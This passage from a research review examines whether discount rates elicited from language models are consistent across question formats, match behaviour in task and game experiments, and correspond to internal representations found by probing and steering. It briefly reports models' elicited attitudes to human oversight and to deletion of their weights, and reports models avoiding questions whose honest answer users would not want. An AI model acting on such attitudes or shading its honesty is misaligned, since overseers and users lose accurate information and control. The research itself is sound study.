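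Some outcomes had coefficients much higher than the average. Human oversight had a coefficient of 0.894, so the differences between models in their attitude to oversight mostly remained when the instrument changed. Four outcomes, including deletion of the model's weights, had a coefficient of zero.

### How far the result can be trusted

The main analysis covers five of the eight models and leaves out Llama, Hermes (a model built on Llama) and Claude, because the method needs a score in every cell. Claude refused 18.4% of the scored requests, and when Hung asked for an exchange rate directly, every answer that could be scored was exactly zero.

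Gemini stayed in the analysis although 96% of its exchange rates were also zero, and nearly constant answers are weak evidence of what a model prefers. The result does not depend on including Gemini, because the instrument-dependent share stays between 78.4% and 93.4% when any one instrument or model is left out. Leaving out four outcomes that didn't suit the verbal scale reduces the share to 77.7%.

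The two instruments may not have been meant to measure the same thing. The forced choice tests which of two outcomes the model prefers, whereas the points game tests whether it will give up a goal that the prompt has just set. A model could dislike deletion and still follow the instruction to collect points. Low agreement shows that a researcher can't substitute one instrument for the other, but it doesn't show which, if either, measures a preference.

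### What may carry over to discount rates

None of the 15 outcomes is a discount rate. The closest is the timing of the model's retirement, which has a coefficient of only 0.092. We can infer little from it about how a model trades money against delay.

So far, the rates of GPT-4o and both Qwen models have changed greatly with the question. Discount rates might still be more consistent across questions than attitudes to deletion or oversight, because a payment of $75 in 61 days means the same in every format, while a capability restriction of "6 out of 10" is vague. A capable model could also apply the same interest rate to every question about money.

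Hung's 87.6% can't be applied directly to discount rates. Before the analysis, Hung standardised the scores within each combination of model and instrument, which removes any difference in overall level between the combinations. That makes sense for comparing how models rank 15 outcomes, but a discount rate is a level, so the analysis can't show whether a model with a low discount rate on one instrument would also have a low one on another.

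The point about repetition probably applies here too. Fish and colleagues collected plenty of answers for estimating a rate in their format, but more answers of the same kind can't show whether a different format would give the same rate. Agreement between similar formats is also weak evidence. The Kirby items and a price list both offer choices between dated sums, so it would be stronger evidence if the rate from either one matched the rate implied by a model's advice on how much to spend each year.

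A proper test would present the same amounts and delays to the same models in four formats: single choices, price lists, adaptive searches and open questions. It would state who receives the money and compare the extra sum each model required for the delay instead of k. It should also include people, because their answers depend on the format too. *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025) compared the United States and Japan and reported a correlation of −0.34 between k from the Kirby items and participants' willingness to wait on a separate measure. Scoring the same Kirby answers by the share of choices for the later reward gave a correlation of 0.57.

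If the test included people, changing the format would also help to distinguish the imitation view from the sceptic's, because a model that imitates people should change its rate only where people change theirs.

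## Whether stated choices match what models do

Even if every question format gave the same discount rate, a model might act quite differently when it could gain something by waiting. The hardest test for an elicited rate is criterion validity, which is whether the rate matches what the model does in such cases.

Since no money changes hands, a model's stated choices have to be checked against something the model does. Ideally, the model would receive the option it chose and also go through the delay. Researchers have come much closer to giving models the chosen option than to making them go through the delay.

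### Choosing a task and then doing it

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published three experiments in which 20 models chose between two tasks and then had to start on the one they picked.

In one experiment, models had to choose between two tasks of the same kind, one twice as long as the other, such as converting 40 temperatures to Celsius or converting 80. Some kinds of task were tedious, like converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically. Others were creative, like writing crossword clues or metaphors. Each model faced 900 such choices.

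The models usually chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative, even when both kinds of work needed the same number of tokens, so they were not just avoiding long answers. This gap was wider in more capable models. Its correlation with capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that answered without reasoning, though the second correlation could be due to chance.

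In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora, but 20 were "leisure" questions, which a language model had written to elicit the kind of text that models produce when they can write about anything. Nearly every model favoured the leisure questions over all the human-written ones, often by a wide margin. This preference is hard to interpret because the models also preferred well-written questions, and the leisure questions may have been better written. The models also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear.

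The remaining experiment used professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark. Models favoured scientific and technical work over real estate and retail. To save money, the researchers cut off the work after 300 tokens, but the models didn't know this when they chose.

More capable models generally had stronger and more coherent preferences, but the evidence on coherence was weak for the professional tasks once the researchers excluded models with a strong position bias. Wang and colleagues prefer the results without this exclusion because they consider circular choices incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe behaviour, but a habit of picking the first option doesn't show which task a model prefers.

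Wang and colleagues argue that these choices are revealed preferences because the models have to do the work they choose. They compare the design to incentive-compatible experiments with people, since a model that picks 80 temperatures has to convert all 80. They add that this should hold even if a model suspects it is being tested, since the choice still has consequences and no obvious right answer.

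The argument assumes that it matters to the model which task it does. If converting 80 temperatures is no worse for it than converting 40, the design gives it no reason to choose truthfully. A dispositionalist can reply that no incentive is needed, because preferring a task just means reliably choosing it and then doing it. Either way, the experiments have no hypothetical version in which the models choose without having to work, so they can't show whether stated choices would have predicted the real ones. That comparison justified the use of hypothetical money questions with people.

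They also didn't measure a discount rate, because no option involved a delay. But the result on tedium strengthens the earlier worry that an experiment in which a model spends the delay copying out digits would measure its aversion to the copying.

If a model's stated preferences affect what it does, they should also work as incentives. According to Wang and colleagues, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* found no reliable effect on performance when it used models' preferences as incentives. The models' stated choices were highly consistent, so consistency doesn't guarantee that stated preferences influence behaviour.

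### General principles and described scenarios

Other researchers call a model's choice in a detailed scenario a "revealed preference". Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models 23 general questions, each in 11 wordings, and then gave them related scenarios. One general question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the related scenarios, the model controlled a car that would hit five pedestrians unless it swerved and hit someone else. GPT-4.1 answered yes to the general question and chose to swerve when this would hit one person, but not when it would hit two.

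Gu and colleagues measured the deviation as

D = |P(principle in scenarios) − P(principle in general questions)|

If a model supports paying people by their contribution in 9 of 11 general questions but in only 5 of 10 scenarios, D is |0.50 − 0.82|, or 0.32. D averaged 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral replies to about 84% of the general questions, even though the prompts asked it to choose.

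Some of these deviations aren't contradictions. Someone can accept one death to save five people and still object to two deaths. Another general question is whether people value looks over financial success in a partner. A model can answer that they do and still choose differently when it plays a particular person.

Wang and colleagues object that the car doesn't exist and the model has no reason to think it does, so the choice to swerve is just another stated preference. This seems right. The study usefully compares general answers with specific ones, but neither is an independent standard for judging the other.

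The same objection applies to Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, who tested 24 models. They asked each model to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in pairs, and then inferred a second ranking from its choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. The match between the two rankings depended heavily on whether the model could reply "equal preference" or "depends":

| Where the model could give a neutral answer | Match between the rankings |
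|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varied widely between models |
| Only when comparing values | Much better; for Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 |
| In both parts | Near zero or negative for many models |

Mahajan and colleagues dropped neutral answers before ranking the values. In the value comparisons, this removed weak preferences and improved the match. In the dilemmas, many models answered neutrally so often that too few choices remained for a reliable ranking. Telling the models their own stated ranking before the dilemmas didn't reliably improve the match, and it made the match worse for the Claude models.

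Neither study asked about time. A discounting test could also allow neutral answers, but the researcher shouldn't discard them. The range of amounts for which a model answers "equal" would show where its indifference point lies. An answer of "depends" would suggest that the model has no single rate to report without more information.

### Patience in a simulated job search

In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) inferred discount factors using a standard economic model of job search, without asking about dated payments. Each day, an unemployed worker receives a benefit and one job offer. If the worker accepts, they earn the offered wage every day from then on, and if they refuse, they get another offer the next day.

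Refusing means giving up wages now for the chance of a better job later, so patient workers are choosier. The lowest wage a worker would accept is their reservation wage, R. Let b be the daily benefit and δ the discount factor for one day. A job at wage R is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. At the reservation wage, accepting and refusing are equally good, so

R/(1 − δ) = b + δ × M/(1 − δ)

M is the average of tomorrow's possible offers, counting any offer below R as R, because a worker who refuses such an offer is exactly as well off as one who earns R. Rearranging gives

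δ = (R − b)/(M − b)

Suppose the benefit is $40 and tomorrow's offer is equally likely to be $60, $80, $100 or $120. If the worker's reservation wage is $80, M is (80 + 80 + 100 + 120)/4, or $95, and δ is 40/55, or 0.73.

| Reservation wage | M | Daily discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | $90 | 0.40 |
| $80 | $95 | 0.73 |
| $100 | $105 | 0.92 |

Cook and colleagues also gave the worker a daily chance of dying, which lowers the discount factor. If that chance is 5%, a δ of 0.73 combines a 95% chance of surviving the day with a discount factor of 0.77 for patience alone.

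Researchers offered a range of wages to eight open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters and looked for a wage at which each model switched from refusing to accepting. They counted a switch only if it fit the answers better than a constant probability of accepting, went from refusal to acceptance as the wage rose, and mispredicted fewer than half of the answers both below and above the switch.

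The largest model, Gemma 3, produced 1,080 reservation wages, and 874 of them implied a discount factor. Microsoft's Phi 4 Reasoning Plus produced 618, but only 273 of them implied one. Often the calculation failed because the model would accept a wage below the unemployment benefit. The smallest model, Mistral 7B, accepted almost every offer, so almost none of its answers implied a discount factor.

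The average discount factors were mostly between 0.2 and 0.8. Even at a daily factor of 0.8, $100 due in a week is worth only $21 today. To someone with the average discount rate (k) of Kirby's heroin-dependent group, the same $100 would be worth about $85.

These figures probably don't measure patience. The prompt tells the model to "maximize your lifetime income", which makes a dollar next week as good as a dollar today, apart from the risk of dying. A model that followed this instruction and calculated correctly would have a discount factor of 1, excluding that risk. The low estimates may therefore come from errors in a difficult calculation. The models' responses to the risk of dying also suggest such errors. A higher risk should lower a worker's reservation wage, but it had no detectable effect on the reservation wages of seven of the eight models, and it raised OLMo 2's.

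The estimates also depended on how the problem was framed. Cook and colleagues rewrote the job problem as a decision about when to sell a financial asset, without changing the mathematics. Other things equal, the discount factor of Mistral Small 3.1 was about 0.18 in the asset version and 0.64 in the job version. Phi 4's was higher in the asset version, at 0.58 compared with 0.20. One explanation is that the models recognised the job version as a textbook problem. Giving the models personas explained at most about 6% of the variation.

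The model only accepts or refuses an offer in a described situation, and doesn't go through another day of unemployment if it refuses, although Cook and colleagues call these choices revealed.

### Waiting in simulated minutes

In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) tested whether a model would wait over a series of turns. They adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can have one treat now or two after waiting. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could eat at any point during 20 simulated minutes for a reward of 1, or wait until the end for a reward of 2. At each step, a new prompt gave the number of minutes elapsed, and the model had to answer "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow".

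The model waited to the end in 75.9% of 19,200 runs, ate at the first opportunity in 12.5%, and ate later in 11.6%.

Manakina and colleagues didn't compute a discount rate, and rewards of 1 and 2 could only put a limit on it. An exponential discounter would wait 20 minutes for the larger reward if their discount factor was above about 0.966 per minute. A hyperbolic discounter would wait if their discount parameter, k, was below 0.05 per minute.

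Discounting alone doesn't explain the runs in which the model started to wait and then gave up. The remaining wait gets shorter every minute while the rewards stay the same, so under all three discount functions, a model willing to wait at the start should wait to the end. But random errors could explain these runs. A less than 1% chance of error each minute would be enough.

The personas had a much larger effect. The odds of eating in any given minute were 66 times higher when the model played a child than when it played an adult, and more than seven times higher when it played an older person. They were about 30 times higher for a character who craved sweets than for one who was neutral about them. When the researchers removed both age and appetite from the prompt, nearly every run lasted to the end. The 75.9% therefore reflects the mix of characters more than the model.

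This fits the imitation view well, because the marshmallow test is famous and a prompt about a child who craves sweets strongly suggests how the story should go. Still, the model went through the turns that made up the wait, which a questionnaire doesn't require.

### Choice instruments and play in games

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) compared how three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) responded to 15 choice instruments with how they played three games of up to five rounds. Most of the instruments ask a model to divide money between itself and another person or an environmental cause.

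In one of the games, two players each receive ten tokens per round and can contribute some of them to a common project. A contributed token might return 0.6 tokens to each player. Contributing then raises the total by 0.2 but costs the contributor 0.4. Abels and colleagues fitted the same utility function, up to a constant scale, to the instruments and the games:

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE

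X is the model's own earnings, Y is the partner's, and E is the effect on the environment. The model's weights on money, inequality and the environment are m, q and e, and a is the share of the weight on money that goes to the partner's earnings.

When the models had no persona, a, the weight on the partner's earnings, was about one half on the instruments and close to zero in the games. The models seemed to value the partner's earnings as much as their own when they divided money, but hardly at all when they played. The weight on the environment was also lower in the games. Poor planning can't fully explain this, because even in the last round, when there were no later rounds to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than their stated choices predicted. Their play wasn't just erratic either, since in tests with personas, estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others.

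The partner was a script and the tokens were imaginary, so the model's moves aren't revealed preference in the sense Wang and colleagues require. But each game's history carried over between rounds, and the model had to continue from the results of its earlier moves.

None of the 15 instruments measures time preference. The analysis of the games includes a discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rounds, but there is no elicited rate to compare it with. The analysis also includes a separate probability that the model considers only the current round. A player may ignore the next round out of impatience or a failure to think ahead, and this probability helps distinguish the two, whereas the job-search estimates combine them.

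### A test with delays the model goes through

None of these studies or the discounting studies discussed earlier compares a model's elicited rate with the same model's behaviour over time. Such a test seems feasible, but only for delays measured in turns or working time.

The researcher would first need a reward, such as a kind of task that the model reliably chooses over others. The model would also need to choose two such tasks over one when there is no delay. Extra tool calls for a project would be easier to count, but the best time to receive them would depend on the project, much as the best time to receive money depends on a person's finances.

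The delay would consist of dull work, and the model would have to do the same amount of it whichever option it chose:

| Option | First | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller reward sooner | One preferred task | 50 turns of dull work |
| Larger reward later | 50 turns of dull work | Two preferred tasks |

Both options contain 50 dull turns, so a dislike of dull work wouldn't by itself favour either one. The options differ in when the reward comes and how large it is.

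In the first stage, the researcher would only describe such options and ask the model to choose, with different delays and both orders of presentation. Suppose its answers give a k of 0.02 per turn, and two tasks are worth twice as much to it as one. It should then be indifferent at a delay of

D = (2/1 − 1)/0.02 = 50 turns

The researcher would publish this prediction before the second stage, in which the same version of the model has to carry out what it chooses. If the prediction is right, the model will usually wait when the delay is 25 turns and usually take the single task when the delay is 100. Without a prediction fixed in advance, the researcher could measure the delay in turns, tokens or minutes and report whichever gave the best match.

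The second stage should use fresh conversations. Gu and colleagues warn that a model often gives answers consistent with its earlier ones when both kinds of question appear in the same chat. A match in a shared chat would show only that the model can repeat itself.

One correct prediction could be luck, so the researcher could repeat both stages after instructing the model to be more or less patient, and check whether its stated rate and its actions change together. They could also repeat the test with rewards for a user, such as a short report now or a fuller one after 50 turns. If the stated rate predicted the model's choices only when the rewards were for a user, it would describe how the model acts for users, not a preference about its own tasks.

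The Kirby items give a daily discount rate, k, so testing whether a model acts on it would require an agent that keeps working for weeks or months with access to its earlier notes.

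## Whether anything inside the model corresponds to the rate

Borsboom and colleagues argue that a test measures a property only if that property helps cause the scores. This is hard to check in people, because researchers can't directly increase a person's patience and see whether the questionnaire score changes. With an open-weight language model, researchers can record the network's activity while it answers, change that activity, and see whether the answer changes.

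If something inside the model causes the elicited rate, that would count against the idea that the rate comes mainly from the layout of the question. It wouldn't show whether the rate reflects a preference, an imitated character or a rule for giving advice, because all three would need some internal representation.

### Probing, patching and steering

A language model processes each token through a series of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second step, called the MLP, transforms the result. Both steps add their output to a list of numbers called the residual stream, which passes to the next layer.

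A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations. If a probe can distinguish texts about the short term from texts about the long term, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. For example, a probe could detect which language a prompt is in even if the language had no effect on the model's answer.

Activation patching tests for an effect. Researchers run the model on two prompts that lead to different answers, copy the activity of one component from the first run into the second, and measure how far the answer moves. If y is the gap between the logits of the two possible answers, then

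recovery = (y_patched − y_second) / (y_first − y_second)

Suppose the gap is 4 on the first prompt and −4 on the second, and copying one attention step raises it from −4 to −2. Recovery is then 2/8, or 0.25. The step therefore carries information that affects the choice, but this information could concern anything that differs between the two prompts.

Steering adds a chosen direction v to the residual stream h while the model runs:

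h ← h + αv

The direction is often the difference between the model's average activity on two sets of texts, and α sets how strongly it is applied. If the answers shift as expected, and a random direction of the same size doesn't shift them in the same way, the direction can influence the answers. The model may still not rely on it in ordinary use, and applying it strongly can disrupt other abilities.

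### Where one small model processes time

Rios-Sialer and colleagues used all these methods on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model that chose the undeliverable payment about half the time in their deadline test. It has 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35.

The dataset for the main probes had 300 questions, each with a short-term and a long-term answer that contained no words about time. One question was what an organisation should focus on. Its short-term answer was "firefighting and troubleshooting", and its long-term answer was "culture-building and capability development". The model was given each answer as text, and the probe was trained on the model's activity at the last token. At layer 26, the probe classified 119 of the 120 held-out answers correctly (99.2%). Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.

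However, the model hadn't chosen any of these answers, so the result shows that its activity differs between short-term and long-term texts, not that it prefers either. The probe was also about 80% accurate at layer 0, which suggests that much of the difference comes from the words themselves.

The patching experiment used choices between dated payments. One pair of prompts differed only in a 24-token passage that set a time horizon of eight months. The model chose $20,000 in six months with the passage and $500,000 in ten years without it. Across 71 pairs, the attention step in layer 24 had the largest effect. Replacing its activity with activity from the other prompt removed about 56% of the difference between the two answers.

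The probes, the patching and two faster approximations of patching all pointed to layers 17 to 35. That is more than half of the network, so their agreement isn't very informative. Every method except probing also singled out attention in layer 24, which is more impressive.

But these results mostly concern deadlines. In 57 of the 71 pairs, both prompts stated a time horizon, whereas an ordinary discounting question has none. In the ten pairs where neither prompt stated one, the effect was weaker and came mainly from attention in layers 21 and 22. Ten pairs are too few to establish how the model handles delay when no horizon is stated.

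Attention in layer 24 was also important when the model classified goals as short-term or long-term, such as cooking a family dinner or becoming a top chef, although that task involves no rewards to weigh. Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave open whether the two tasks share a representation of time or only a mechanism for producing a decision. They also found that probes in the same region could detect errors in a chain of arithmetic with about 95% accuracy, so the region isn't specific to time.

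The result may not carry over to larger models either. In nine Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, attention had its largest effect about 60% to 70% of the way through the network. Peak recovery from a single attention step was around 0.9 in the smallest models, though those figures are unreliable. In models with at least 4 billion parameters it was between 0.18 and 0.30, so no single step could restore most of the choice.

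### From a time horizon to a choice

The chat format inserts a few fixed tokens between a user's message and the model's reply to mark the change of turn. Rios-Sialer and colleagues recorded the model's activity at these tokens for 4,588 prompts and plotted it along the directions in which it varied most.

At the first boundary token, the model's representations of the prompts were arranged by time horizon, from seconds to centuries, but those that led to short-term choices overlapped with those that led to long-term choices. Three tokens later, the two groups were clearly separate. The attention outputs changed in a similar way, which suggests that attention helps turn information about the horizon into a choice.

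Some separation is to be expected because the model is about to write its answer, so the plots show roughly when the choice forms but not whether the model has weighed money against delay. The separation could also partly reflect the order of the options, which determined many of this model's choices in the deadline test.

### Why the best layers for reading and steering differ

Rios-Sialer and colleagues built their steering direction from the average difference in activations between long-term and short-term answers at layer 26, where the probe was most accurate. They added it at different layers while the model processed 20 new questions with worded answers. The score is the average log-probability per token of the long-term answer minus that of the short-term answer.

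| Layer steered, with α = 20 | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.17 |
| 19 | 0.72 |
| 22 | 0.68 |
| 23 | 0.56 |
| 26 | 0.40 |

Steering at layer 22 with α at 50 had the largest effect, raising the score by 1.22, to 1.39. This corresponds to a factor of e^1.22, or about 3.4, in the relative odds of long-term answers. Because the score is an average over tokens, this doesn't mean that the model would choose long-term answers 3.4 times as often. The 20 questions didn't include the Kirby items, so the experiment didn't test whether steering changes k.

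The gap between layers probably arises because the most important attention steps have already run by layer 26. The activity there is still easy to read, but changing it is too late to affect those steps. A direction added at layers 19 to 22 can still influence the attention steps that follow.

The size of the push may also matter. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* reports that in Qwen3-32B, a larger model, the overall size of the residual stream rose from 202 at layer 24 to 355 at layer 48. A push of fixed strength is therefore weaker relative to the stream in later layers. If the smaller model is similar, part of the gap is due to the push's relative strength rather than to time.

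### Steering choices about money

The experiment on Qwen3-32B tested whether steering changes the model's answers about dated payments. The researchers derived the steering direction from written answers such as "What we can deliver in the next 30 days" and "What position we want in 10 years". They pushed the model's activity in this direction, or the opposite one, while it answered a user's questions about taking money now or later. The table shows the results for layer 40 at the greatest steering strength.

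| Push | Average multiple needed to wait | Share of choices for the later sum |
|---|---|---|
| Toward the short term | 8.34 | 36.3% |
| None | 2.67 | 54.7% |
| Toward the long term | 1.12 | 80.4% |

The unsteered model advised giving up $100 now for about $267 later, on average over 12 delays from one hour to ten years. Steering the model toward the short term raised the later amount to $834, and steering it toward the long term lowered it to $112.

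Random directions of the same size had smaller effects and did not consistently move the rate the expected way. This is good evidence that something inside the model can change the elicited rate. Most of the change occurred at long delays. This counts against a simple bias toward the word "now" or "later", which should affect short delays too.

The evidence comes from one model with its reasoning switched off, and the strongest steering interventions were large compared with the model's normal activity. The researchers also didn't compare steering with instructing the model to think about the long term.

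### What the direction could encode

The long-term answers used to find the direction also tend to be more abstract and less urgent, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have steered this broader style of answer. Steering the model moderately toward the long term also improved its travel plans on a set of commonsense checks, while steering it toward the short term made them worse. Planning a trip doesn't require a choice between sooner and later rewards, so the direction affects more than discounting.

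Researchers can build a steering direction using only words about a topic. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one built from the average difference between a model's activity on words associated with risk and words associated with safety. A similar direction for time could make the future more prominent, as mentioning retirement in the prompt might, without representing the value of a later payment.

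Building the direction from money choices would remove some of these differences in style. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a "myopia" direction built from questions such as whether to take $10 now or $100 after a week. But the options still differ in both their words about time and their value.

The direction could also encode a persona's patience, or an estimate of what suits the user, since the money questions ask for advice. The table shows how a researcher could distinguish three of the possibilities by measuring activity along the direction.

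| Change | If it encodes the topic of time | If it encodes a persona's patience | If it encodes the later payment's value to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The later sum doubles but the date stays the same | Little change | Little change | Rises |
| An impatient character replaces a patient one, with the same offer | Little change | Falls | Little change, if the value is the same under every persona |
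| The prompt adds a passage about the distant future that has no bearing on the offer | Rises | Little change | Little change |

Gilg and colleagues made similar checks in their study of choices between tasks. For example, they used a separate text encoder to see how much of the probe's success the wording of the tasks could explain. Without such checks, finding a direction that shifts answers about money doesn't show that the direction represents the model's own valuation.

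### Risk and patience

Steering a model along a direction found by studying another trait can also change the elicited rate. Leng and Nguyen, in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs* (2025), used prompts that elicited cautious or risk-seeking answers to find a "risk axis" in the activity of several models. Steering a model toward risk-seeking lowered its implied discount rate, and steering it toward risk aversion raised the rate.

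A simple calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose a perfectly patient chooser thinks that a payment due in a year has a 90% chance of arriving. They are indifferent between $100 today and a later sum X when

0.9 × u(X) = u(100)

Here u(x) is the utility of receiving x dollars, and its shape reflects the chooser's attitude to risk.

| Attitude to risk | u(x) | X | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
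| Averse | √x | $123 | 23% |
| Neutral | x | $111 | 11% |
| Seeking | x² | $105 | 5% |

The results are the same if the payment is certain and 0.9 is the discount factor for utility. Either way, the elicited rate changes with the chooser's attitude to risk while their patience stays the same.

Leng and Nguyen describe the effect in the models as the reverse of the human pattern, in which more risk-averse people tend to be more patient. This is some evidence that the models don't imitate people accurately, but the comparison isn't exact, because the human finding is a correlation across people who differ in many ways, whereas steering changes the activity of one model. Comparing risk aversion and patience across many models or personas would be closer to the human studies.

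For now, researchers shouldn't treat a model's elicited rate as a measure of patience separate from its attitude to risk, because two models with different rates might differ mainly in how they respond to uncertainty. Also measuring choices between lotteries would help distinguish the two, as would finding a direction that changes choices about delay but not choices about risk. Steering along the risk axis had only a weak effect on how models divided money with another person, so the axis doesn't affect every economic choice equally.

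### The discount factor used in training

The discount factor in reinforcement learning, γ, might seem to be the obvious source of a model's discount rate. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of training methods, gives the standard formula for the return, the total that training tries to increase:

G_t = R_(t+1) + γR_(t+2) + γ²R_(t+3) + …

R is the reward at each later step (a token or a turn in a conversation), and the sum runs to the final step, T. If the only reward comes at the end, the formula becomes

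G_t = γ^(T−t−1) × R_T

According to the survey, nearly all training frameworks for language models set the discount factor γ to 1, so the return is the same however long the answer is. If γ were also the model's discount factor for money, models trained this way would have a discount rate of zero. Elicited rates are usually well above zero and vary widely between models and between questions.

A γ below 1 wouldn't determine the elicited rate either. Suppose a model answers a Kirby item during training with one token, "now" or "later", and a grader immediately scores the answer. Both answers end at the same step, so γ discounts their rewards equally. The rewards in the formula are the grader's scores, not the $55 and $75 in the question, and the 61 days aren't steps. Training favours whichever answer the grader scores higher. A grader that rewarded waiting could therefore produce a low elicited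 rate whatever γ was, so nobody can work out γ from the model's answers.

Training with a lower γ does affect how many turns a model takes. *ProCredit* (2026) shows that an extra turn that makes no progress reduces the credit for earlier turns by 1 − γ times the discounted value of the rewards still to come. At γ = 0.95 the reduction is 5% of that value, and at γ = 1 it is zero. Models trained with discounting used fewer turns and lost accuracy mainly on medium and hard tasks.

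*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that discounted reinforcement learning shortened answers to school mathematics problems by 22% in one model and 13% in another, with no significant change in accuracy. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that lowering the discount factor γ on the reward for correct answers made a model quickly abandon approaches that didn't seem to lead straight to a solution.

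Giving up on a line of reasoning early looks somewhat like impatience, and a model trained this way might also be less willing to do 50 turns of dull work for a larger reward. The effect may not extend to choices about money. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model that differ only in the discount factor γ and giving both the same choices between payments on different dates.
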